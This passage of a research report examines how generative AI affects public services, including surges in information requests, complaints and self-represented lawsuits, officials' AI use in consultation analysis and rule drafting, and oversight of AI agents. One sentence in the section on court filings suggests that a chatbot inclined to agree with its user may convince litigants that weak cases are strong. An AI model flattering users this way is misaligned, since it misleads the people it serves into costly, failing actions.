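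Schmitz and colleagues found little sign of AI agents working through government websites on their own. But while officials can often recognise a machine-written letter, a short online form looks the same whether a person or a machine filled it in, so some automated requests may go unnoticed.

The study cannot prove that AI caused any of these surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those series began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The search kept only cases where somebody had blamed AI, so it can't show what share of public services is affected, and it could have missed many real surges that nobody discussed in public. Schmitz and colleagues reply that a rival explanation would need many bodies in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. But their mistakes may not be independent, because officials read the same news,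 and an overstretched office has a reason to prefer an outside cause. The evidence that requests have become longer and more complicated is fairly good, since officials have to read them, but the number of extra requests AI has produced is much less certain.

### How a small rise makes a long queue

Suppose an office can clear 100 cases a week and cases arrive at random. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time a case spends there, in weeks, is 1 divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals:

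average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an office can handle 100 cases a week and receives 90, the average case takes about half a working day. If it receives 99, the average case takes a full week. Ten percent more requests make people wait ten times as long, because cases come in bunches and staff cannot save up their idle hours. The office needs spare time to catch up after each bunch, and at 99 cases a week it has hardly any.

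Above 100 arrivals a week, the queue keeps growing, so there is no stable average. At 110, the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year, so a new request waits more than five weeks. If arrivals then fell back to 90, the office would need another year to clear the backlog.

Longer requests can also create a backlog, because they reduce the number an office can handle. Suppose arrivals stay at 90 a week but each request takes a quarter longer to handle, because it runs to eleven pages and cites cases that don't exist. The office can now clear only 80 a week, so the backlog again grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. Even if each request took only a tenth longer, the average time from arrival to answer would rise from half a day to more than a week.

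Real offices are more flexible than this model. Staff can hurry, skim, or deal with the easy cases first, so overload may first appear as worse answers. Delay can also create more work, because people write to ask about their cases, and an AI agent can do that every day.

The ICO quickly fell behind as complaints rose. Data protection complaints, which are about the misuse of personal information, rose from 42,315 in 2024/25 to 76,743 in 2025/26, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*. Local Government Lawyer reported that the share handled within six months fell from 98% to 69%. The ICO responded to 27.4% within 90 days, against a target of 80%. Freedom of information complaints rose more slowly, from 7,369 to 10,713. Miller reports that Warren Seddon, who runs the ICO's freedom of information work, told MPs he could not say definitively that AI was behind the increase.

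### Complaints and information requests

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the 2,264 that Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* gives for 2024. The Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* attributes the rise partly to people who learned about the office from AI tools.

About 70% of the increase came from complaints outside the Ombudsman's remit, such as those about national courts or healthcare, which rose by 62% to 2,249. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, often because the person had not first approached the institution concerned. But the office also opened 492 inquiries, 19% more than in 2024, so some of the new complainants presumably had a case. That is roughly one extra inquiry for every fifteen extra complaints, all of which a staff of about 75 had to read.

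Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, rose even more steeply, from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The Supervisor linked the increase to AI tools and found most of the complaints inadmissible.

Complaints to national ombudsmen in Britain seem to have more substance. *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), a briefing by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), compares six British schemes, whose caseloads rose by between 16% and 42% in the two years to 2024–25. Four of the schemes reported the share of complaints they upheld at least in part, which ranged from 71% to 86%. These rates cover only complaints that reached a decision, so they overstate the merit of complaints overall,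 but they do not suggest a surge in frivolous ones. PHSO lists AI as one of three causes of the rise, along with struggling public services and greater public awareness of ombudsmen.

For *Generative complaints*, the journalist Rosenbaum collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend in complaints. He thinks AI is probably part of the cause, but calls the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. He also cites an American study that detected machine-written text in 18% of complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator. That is better evidence that people use AI to complain, but it does not show how many would have complained without it.

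Freedom-of-information requests to British government departments rose by 21% in 2025, from 38,536 to 46,545. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, prefers this figure to the total for all central government bodies, which rose from 83,041 to 94,526, the most since monitoring began in 2005 (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). The total includes a great many requests to the National Archives for old military service records. The Ministry of Defence used to hold these records and did not count requests for them as freedom-of-information requests.

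Growth then almost stopped. Departments received 11,517 requests in the first quarter of 2026, only 239 more than a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). The first quarter of 2025 was already only slightly below that year's quarterly average, so the rise looks more like a step around the start of 2025 than a steady climb. This is slight evidence against the expectation that requests will keep rising as AI spreads. Departments answered 88% of requests on time, down from 91%, so they were under some strain but far from collapse.

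Councils may be more affected. The political scientist Ben Worthy surveyed council information officers in January 2025 and again a year later. He told the House of Commons Procedure Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the officers' impression was that about 5% of requests were AI-assisted in the first survey and 11% in the second. They also told him that such requests often need more correspondence, which a count of requests does not capture, though some said AI had made requests more to the point.

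The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, advises public bodies on AI-written requests but does not change the law. Under the guidance, a request is not invalid just because the person used AI or cited a legal ruling that doesn't exist. Officials may ask the person to clarify. They may refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, but must then help the person narrow it. They may also refuse a vexatious request, for instance when someone uses AI to send the same question repeatedly or only to disrupt the office.

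The cost limit is £600 for central government and £450 for other public bodies. It works fairly well for AI-written requests because it limits the work any one request can cause, however long the request is. In the first quarter of 2026, central government refused 2,196 requests on cost and only 158 as vexatious. Rosenbaum reports that ministers were considering a lower limit, and that journalists and campaigners doubted it would save much money.

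New Zealand seems to be coping well. Its Public Service Commission (2026) reported that 101 agencies completed 44,431 official information requests in the first half of the year, the most since reporting began in 2016, and answered 98.4% on time. But that was only about 3% more than in the previous six months, so the agencies have not faced a rise like the European Ombudsman's 54%.

### Fees, forms and machines

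Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures such as advice on using AI. Governments can either discourage requests or handle more of them.

| Response | Share of the 84 cases | Example | Time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction: fees, limits, appearing in person | 17% | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation | Days to months | Shuts out people with good reasons to ask |
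| Reducing what a successful request brings | Not counted | The United States cut poverty assistance in the 1990s | Usually a new law | Hurts people who qualify |
| Redesign: guided forms, identity checks, payment without application | 15%, all small changes | South Korea set up a service for checking that case numbers are genuine | Up to years for large reforms | Expensive, and needs several agencies to cooperate |
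| AI in processing | 25% | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates | Quick for single steps | Legal limits on automated decisions |

Schmitz and colleagues do not expect a flood of requests to bring public offices to a halt, because they think fees and limits will probably contain it, as they have in earlier surges. They expect governments to choose these measures because nothing else works fast enough once a surge has begun. Fees and limits would also reduce access, especially for poor people and those less comfortable with computers. The study did not measure whether any of the responses it recorded worked, so the forecast rests mainly on precedent.

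In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking a claim to an employment tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck the fees down because they prevented people from getting justice. The fees had not improved the quality of claims either, since a smaller share succeeded after they were introduced.

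Fees sort claims badly. If people file when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, a £20 fee stops someone who is certain to recover £15 but not someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of £5,000, which is worth £50 on average. Refunding the fee to people who succeed would help, though poor claimants would still have to find the money first.

The forecast is weaker for long requests. Fees and limits on the number of requests reduce how many arrive, but complexity rose in 90% of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that friction may do nothing about a forty-page letter from someone who has written only once. An office would have to limit length or the staff time spent on each request, as the British cost limit does. Some kinds of friction will also become less effective. Software already passes many of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and a confusing website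 deters an agent less each year. Other kinds are illegal in many places, since many countries forbid charging people to apply for welfare.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments build digital identity checks into the most exposed services before a surge comes. An office that knows who is asking can allow each person, say, ten requests a year. That limit would hardly affect an ordinary citizen but would stop someone from sending a thousand. The checks would, however, exclude people without a digital identity and make it harder to ask an awkward question anonymously.

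In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering complaints that arrived by e-mail. It now answers them with a standard reply that explains its remit and links to an online form, which guides people through what a valid complaint needs. Complaints outside its remit had made up about 67% of the total between January and October, but they were only 47% of those that arrived in the last two months of 2025. Two months is a short trial, and the figures do not show how many people with valid complaints gave up after getting the standard reply. Still, the form is much less of a burden than a fee, and it makes people check whether they have come to the right office, which a fee does not.

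Another approach is to make one answer serve many people. The charity mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes information requests and the replies. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, mySociety argues that publishing answers limits demand by itself, because the next person can find the information without asking. This works for questions about a council's spending on consultants, but not for a disability claim, where the answer helps only one person. Planning disputes are harder still, because a win for one side is a loss for the other, so each has a reason to write more. mySociety warns that officials who treat the number of objections as a measure of public feeling will learn less and less from it.

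Eddie Copeland, who directs an innovation team for London's councils, has proposed that councils put their services behind a login, answer simple questions with AI and publish as much as they can. Miller sees a problem with the AI answers, because chatbots often suggest an information request when they cannot find the answer online, and a council's own chatbot would have no more published data to draw on. She also doubts that councils will publish much more. In late 2026 the government began consulting on whether to abolish the code that requires English councils to publish their spending over £500, their senior salaries and their parking income, arguing that there is little evidence it strengthens accountability. People could still request the same figures under the Freedom of Information Act.

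## What changes inside government when officials use AI?

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether clinics that inject cosmetic fillers should need a licence. Officials read letters from injured customers, summarise the medical evidence, ask the public for its views, sort the replies and draft a rule. A minister signs it, and a clinic that objects can challenge it in court. At each step before the signature, some officials already use AI, mostly to read and write.

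Many officials started using AI before their organisations had adopted it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public workers in ten countries. In the seven EU countries, 65% used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. In Britain, 55% used it, up from 22% in a 2023 survey. The respondents came from an online panel whose members are probably keener on technology than most public workers, so actual use is likely to be lower. More than half of the respondents said there was not enough guidance.

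### Intake, summaries and the 26 minutes

The first step is sorting the post. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives about 25,000 letters and e-mails a day and uses AI to pick out those from people who may be at risk, so that staff can read them first. A mistake at this step is hard to notice because a letter that the software ranks low is delayed rather than refused, and the sender never learns why.

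From October to December 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. That average is based on guesses by 7,115 users, who each picked a range from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. The evaluators used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Still, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without the tool.

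The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, also ran its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 licence holders kept usable diaries of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they estimated it would have taken without it. The evaluators then corrected for wasted work. If an official spent half an hour making a picture for a slide and thought it would have taken two hours by hand, they counted an hour and a half saved. If she threw the picture away, or would not have made one without Copilot, they counted half an hour lost.

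| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an e-mail | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The department also watched eleven people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those using Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without it. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, and they made slides faster but with many more mistakes. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

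The two trials nearly agree on how much time was saved. Multiplying the corrected savings by the number of tasks in the diaries gives about two hours per person per week, or roughly 25 minutes a day, compared with 26 minutes in the other trial. But the department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Some officials spent the time on more demanding work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Even a draft that is ready early may sit in the same queue for a minister's signature. The department also barely looked for productivity gains, writing that this "was not a key aim" and that it had collected little data on the question.

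Neither trial had a proper comparison group. The DWP's own trial, from October 2024 to March 2025, had a better one. DWP (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But staff had volunteered for licences or been nominated by colleagues, and all the outcomes were still self-reported. The trial also left out jobcentre staff, who work where most of the public meets the department.

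Self-reports of time saved can be badly wrong. Users in a British trial of AI coding assistants reported saving 56 minutes a day, but the evaluators warned of optimism bias and overlap between tasks, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. When the evaluation organisation METR timed 16 experienced programmers in early 2025, they took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so all these trials probably understate what current ones can do, though people are presumably no better at estimating their own time.

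Officials may feel more productive with AI without government getting more done. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 79% of users said AI made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what was expected of them. They also point out that British public service productivity grew by just 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, during two decades of digital programmes. De Silva et al. (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, registered a trial in Sri Lanka that will test whether officials with an AI research tool make more use of evidence in policy. That is a more useful measure than how many minutes officials think they saved.

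### Sorting what the public says

A ministry that asks the public about cosmetic clinics may get thousands of replies to analyse. The British government's tool for this is called Consult. According to the Incubator for AI, the government team that built it, a language model first reads the replies to each question and proposes a list of themes. The policy team then adds, edits or removes themes and approves the list. Finally, the model assigns each reply to one or more themes.

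*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the AI tool Consult on a real Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures and found it generally good at assigning replies to themes. Human reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, according to the Digital Government Hub. The evaluation called for better ways to notice themes the model had missed.

Consult later did a much larger job, sorting more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult's choices matched at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other 55% of the time.

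That comparison favors the software, because it had two chances to match and each human group had one. If any two reviewers match 55% of the time, a third reviewer of the same kind would match at least one of them about 80% of the time, assuming the matches are independent (1 − 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.80). A fairer measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reviewer assigns wrong themes or misses right ones. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two human groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. Consult was therefore about as consistent as the experts or slightly better, which is still impressive at that price.

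The checking had changed, though. The experts spent 22 hours on 50,000 responses, less than two seconds each, so they can only have looked at a sample or at the overall pattern. The team read responses from stakeholders closely by hand, but an ordinary customer who wrote in about her water bill may have had no human reader.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a similar tool. The department says it runs around 55 consultations a year. In one test, people and software analysed the responses separately. In the other, a live pilot, reviewers corrected the software's labels, and the evaluators compared the original labels with the corrected ones. The pilot shows how the tool works in an office, but it can overstate agreement, because a busy reviewer who leaves a doubtful label unchanged counts as agreeing with it. English planning authorities that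 piloted another tool, PlanAI, found it powerful with large volumes but no replacement for officers' expertise, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

When AI summarises public comments for officials, the choice of themes matters more than the sorting. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 1,260 public comments about an American rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four could tell support from opposition with 93–96% accuracy. But one model found an average of 137 themes and another 237, and different models hardly ever used the same labels, partly because they worded the same idea differently. When the models had to use a list of themes written by experts, the deep disagreements disappeared from the results, but the comments were as ambiguous as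 before. A person who labelled 40 of the comments often came up with readings that none of the models had offered. A minister who reads only one model's summary cannot know which arguments another model would have included.

### Drafting rules in twenty minutes

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough," and he wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

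At a demonstration for more than 100 staff, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the legal text that would change the regulations. The department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. Two federal technology officials doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim marketing.

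The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025. Its cabinet set up an office to draft and amend laws with AI and expected lawmaking to become 70% faster, though no one has yet measured the result. The clearest case of an AI-written law is a much smaller one, an ordinance about stolen water meters that the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed unanimously in 2023. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text.

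Faster drafting saves less time than these plans suggest, because drafting is only part of making a rule. An American agency usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, and the White House office that reviews major rules can take up to 90 days for each review. If drafting takes six months and everything else takes twelve, instant drafting would cut the total from 18 months to 12. Any further cut would have to come from the time people have to object, review and reconsider. Transportation staff also told ProPublica that the hard part is knowing the subject and the case law, and the department had lost more than 100 lawyers in a year.

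### Who signs, and after how much reading

In most governments a named person still signs official documents. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a Brazilian audit office where the responsible official reviewed every AI-assisted document and the head of the unit then validated it. This works as long as both have time to check properly. If, for example, the head needs an hour per document and AI raises the unit's output from 20 documents a week to 60, her checking would grow from 20 hours a week to 60. She would have to leave drafts waiting, hire help or skim, and people outside the unit would see the same procedure even if she skimmed.

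An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has said openly that officials cannot keep up with checking AI output, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. A "human in the loop" is a person who checks what AI produces before it takes effect. Governments adopt AI partly because they are short of staff, and the same shortage leaves fewer people to check its output.

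### Reasons, appeals and blame

Courts in most democracies can overturn a decision if the government cannot justify it. American judges may set aside a rule that is arbitrary, and the agency has to show that it considered the evidence and answered the significant public comments. Since a 1943 Supreme Court ruling, the agency must also defend the rule on the grounds it gave at the time, not on new ones.

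This duty is awkward for AI-written rules because a language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision, including one that somebody made for another reason or without thinking. Officials who had to write the reasons themselves often found weak arguments before a judge did. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn rules linked to AI. Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) describes critics' fears that agencies will find AI-assisted decisions harder to explain. An agency that uses AI to find the relevant studies and then makes its own argument should face much less legal risk.

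Someone challenging a decision also needs to see how officials reached it. Under US National Archives guidance, staff who use AI for "personal convenience" need not keep its output under the usual rules on records (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). That is sensible for a tidied-up e-mail, but if an official reads only an AI summary of a 300-page file, that summary may be the basis of her decision, and it may be gone by the time of the appeal. American agencies are also using AI to black out parts of the records they release, according to a Washington Post investigation described in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026).

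The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine takes alone, unless a contract, a specific law or their own consent allows it. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so adding a token human signature is not a reliable way to avoid the rule. German law lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only where a statute permits it and the official has no discretion. Under that rule, AI could calculate a housing allowance if a statute allowed it, but could not decide alone whether a family's circumstances are exceptional. Britain loosened its version of the EU rule in 2025, and most automated decisions there are now lawful if people can contest them and have a person review them.

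Governments have also begun to record who is responsible for an AI tool. DSIT's *Consult*, an official public record, lists a senior responsible owner for the software of that name. That person is responsible for the tool, but not for what a minister does with its results. If the software missed an important objection, its builder could blame the policy team that signed off the themes, and the team could blame the software.

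Two scandals from before language models show what happens when such gaps occur together. From 2015 the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared benefit claims with tax records. These gave only yearly income, so the software spread it evenly over the year. A student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The government would tell her she owed money and leave her to prove otherwise. It raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it conceded in court in 2019.

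In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded years of payments back over small errors. Its risk model chose which applications to check and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials who checked those files were not told why the model had chosen them. For years, the courts upheld the harsh rule behind the repayment demands. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

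In both cases people made the worst choices, and the software quickly applied them to huge numbers of families. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, note that researchers often attribute such failures to too much attention to the moment of decision and too little to the steps before and after it. Australia's system used data that was wrong for the purpose, and in both countries people found it very hard to get mistakes corrected.

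### Supervising agents

AI agents make oversight harder because they carry out many steps on their own. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six officials from German federal, state and city agencies. In these agencies, separate units check digital projects for data protection, security and accessibility, and can veto them. The units step in at events such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and mostly stop checking once they have given approval. Some officials described their dealings with these units as adversarial and said they scaled down their projects in advance to avoid trouble.

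An agent gives such a unit far more to review. Suppose an agent handles 200 applications a day and 2% raise a question that takes a data protection officer 15 minutes. The officer would spend an hour a day on that one agent, and twenty agents would keep nearly three officers busy full-time. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want most supervision to move to the staff who work alongside the agent and know the cases, with some central control and auditing. They acknowledge that these staff are already overloaded, often lack technical training, and may come to judge cases the way the agent does. Six interviews in one country, with people recruited through a course on AI, cannot show how common the problem is, but the arithmetic would be similar anywhere.

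An agency could test an agent thoroughly before letting it work, but it will not find a suitable ready-made test. Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to examine 1,304 papers on tests of agents, and experts validated the method. They looked for tests that used realistic public administration tasks, linked them into whole processes, and reported cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all their criteria. This is little evidence of how good the agents are, and an agency can still build a test from its own old cases, as the British government did for Consult.

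The best-known case for going further is *The Agentic State* (2025), by Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, and colleagues. They want governments to redesign services around agents instead of adding AI to existing procedures. Officials would set goals and limits, agents would handle routine work across departments, and supervisors would monitor the results continuously instead of approving each step. A widow might report her husband's death once, and agents would stop his pension, start her survivor's benefit and update the land register. Schmitz and colleagues accept part of this case because public work is often repetitive, consistent and well documented, which suits automation. But the full benefits depend on services that are digital from end to end, and many offices still run partly on paper and old databases.

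The proposal is much easier to defend when the state is giving something than when it is taking something away. Since 2015 Austria has paid family allowance to most new parents without an application, using the birth register and no language model. A mistake there usually means that the treasury loses a little money or the parents have to apply. If an agent wrongly stops a disabled man's income, he has to find the error and prove it while living without that income.

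## What happens to courts when anyone can draft a lawsuit?

When an agency wrongly stops someone's income and refuses to correct the mistake, the last resort is usually a court. A civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, which says what happened, which law the defendant broke and what the plaintiff wants. People who couldn't afford a lawyer used to write the complaint themselves or give up, and now a chatbot can draft it for them. Courts have fewer ways than councils to limit the extra demand, because a judge has to rule on every properly filed case, however weak, and usually has to explain the decision.

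### More plaintiffs without lawyers

The fullest figures come from the American federal courts, which record whether each plaintiff has a lawyer or is self-represented ("pro se"). Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases from October 2007 to September 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and in 16.94% afterwards. By the summer of 2025 the share had reached 22.3%.

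Before ChatGPT appeared, the share was rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterwards it rose by about three points a year, without an initial jump, as one would expect if people gradually discovered what a chatbot could do. The share went from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases but hardly changed in intellectual property cases, which need much more than a good opening document.

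Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found nearly the same national rise. In all but six states, self-represented people filed more cases in the 2025 fiscal year than in any year from 2005 to 2022. A policy change in one court could not produce that pattern, but a nationwide cause other than AI could.

Cohen-Sasson found that the average number of cases filed in federal courts each quarter rose only 2.9% after ChatGPT, from 36,697 to 37,765. Filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while cases with lawyers fell slightly. Much of the new work is therefore screening. A lawyer has usually checked before filing that the court can hear the dispute and that the alleged conduct would break the law. When a plaintiff files alone, the judge has to check, and American judges must also read the complaint generously, looking for a valid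 claim even if it is badly worded.

Shah and Levy counted entries in the docket, the court's list of every motion, response, order and hearing in a case. For cases that began in the spring of 2025, self-represented litigation produced 158% more entries per court in the first 180 days than it had before AI. There were nearly twice as many of these cases per court, and 38% more entries per case. Yet about the same share of cases ended within 180 days as in 2015–2019. Judges and clerks may have worked harder or given each filing less attention, but the records don't show which.

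### How to tell who used a chatbot

Cohen-Sasson had no direct record of who had used AI, so the study infers it from the wording of 12,842 complaints from people representing themselves. All came from civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other statutes, the two categories where self-representation had grown most. Sentences in AI text vary less in length, certain words appear more often, and the vocabulary is more varied. Cohen-Sasson ranked every complaint on each of these three measures and flagged those whose average rank fell in roughly the top quarter.

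Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of older complaints that the same rule flags. That left 13.9% of freely written complaints and 4.3% of those on a court's standard form, where there is less room for telltale prose. With stricter and looser thresholds, the figure for freely written complaints ranged from 10.3% to 15.4%.

The flagged share rose closely in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but so would almost anything else that climbed steadily for three years. Better evidence is that the three features increasingly appeared in the same documents. They occurred together 1.3 times as often as chance would predict before ChatGPT and 2.6 times as often afterwards, an increase that separate changes in style would not explain well.

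Flagged complaints looked more professional and did worse. The table compares freely written complaints from after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court waived the filing fee | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
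| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where a judgment named a winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last three rows cover only finished cases, and the differences in fee waivers and wins are small enough to be chance. Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the dismissals. A language model easily supplies citations, but American judges want specific facts that make the claim plausible, and only the plaintiff knows those. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may persuade someone that a weak case is strong. The study cannot separate these explanations.

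It cannot prove that AI caused the rise in filings either, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Some flagged plaintiffs in the table also never used a chatbot, and some unflagged ones used one and edited the result, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

On the other hand, some of the 7.5-point dismissal gap could come from timing, even if judges treated flagged and unflagged complaints alike. AI use grew over time, so flagged complaints are newer on average. Of the cases that began in early 2025, only the quick ones had finished when the data ended, and quick endings are often dismissals. Shah and Levy avoided this problem by comparing only cases given the same amount of time to finish, and they saw little change in the quality of self-represented cases as a whole.

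Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and miss paraphrased AI text. Wrongful flags are a weak objection here, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI. Missed AI text is a stronger objection, and it means that 18% is probably too low.

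### Fabricated citations as a measuring stick

State courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases. In November 2026, Stanford researchers published an attempt to measure AI drafting in four of these courts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, so detectors have fewer clues to use, and detector companies may not have trained their products on legal documents.

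To choose the right settings, the researchers needed documents that they knew a machine had helped to write. They found them in a database of cases in which judges had caught people citing rulings that do not exist. Language models sometimes invent a case, with a name, a court and a date, because they generate text that looks like a plausible citation. The researchers compared these filings with a control group, then estimated how many new complaints were closer to them than to complaints from before ChatGPT.

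By this measure, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. Those cases are numerous and mostly follow a template, so the share of all civil complaints is presumably lower. The method may also miss careful users, because its examples of AI drafting came from people careless enough to file a fake citation.

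None of this shows how many of the lawsuits were filed only because of AI. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* notes that new civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, and raises the possibility that AI was responsible. AI seems unlikely to have caused most of the rise, because contract disputes drove it and, in Shah and Levy's sample, AI had written part of only one in a hundred federal complaints in 2023.

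### Germany's social courts

Germany has separate courts for disputes over welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and need no lawyer, so the effort of writing a claim was one of the few things that discouraged people from bringing hopeless cases. Claimants who cannot wait for a full hearing can ask for an urgent order, for example to restore a payment that covers their rent.

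Urgent cases in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, rose by 55% in 2025, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026) by Neue Richter*innenvereinigung. This association of judges attributes part of the rise to AI. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the president of that social court says he thinks AI was largely responsible for the increase there. Both are judging from the filings, since claimants rarely say they used a chatbot.

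Ordinary lawsuits in the same state rose far less, by 9.3% to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The courts had received 89,384 in 2018, before chatbots were widely used. In Hesse, new cases of both kinds also rose in 2025, by 19% to 20,330, but stayed well below the 27,879 of 2018, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Hesse's courts received 46% more new cases than a year earlier.

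*Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent cases against jobcentres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% nationwide in the first seven months of 2026, and that welfare groups instead blame harsher decisions. About a third of the lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 succeeded at least in part. About half of the objections that people won before going to court succeeded because of the office's own mistakes. The court in Hesse also mentions rising living costs. A reform of basic income support took effect only in July 2026, so it can explain little of the increase so far.

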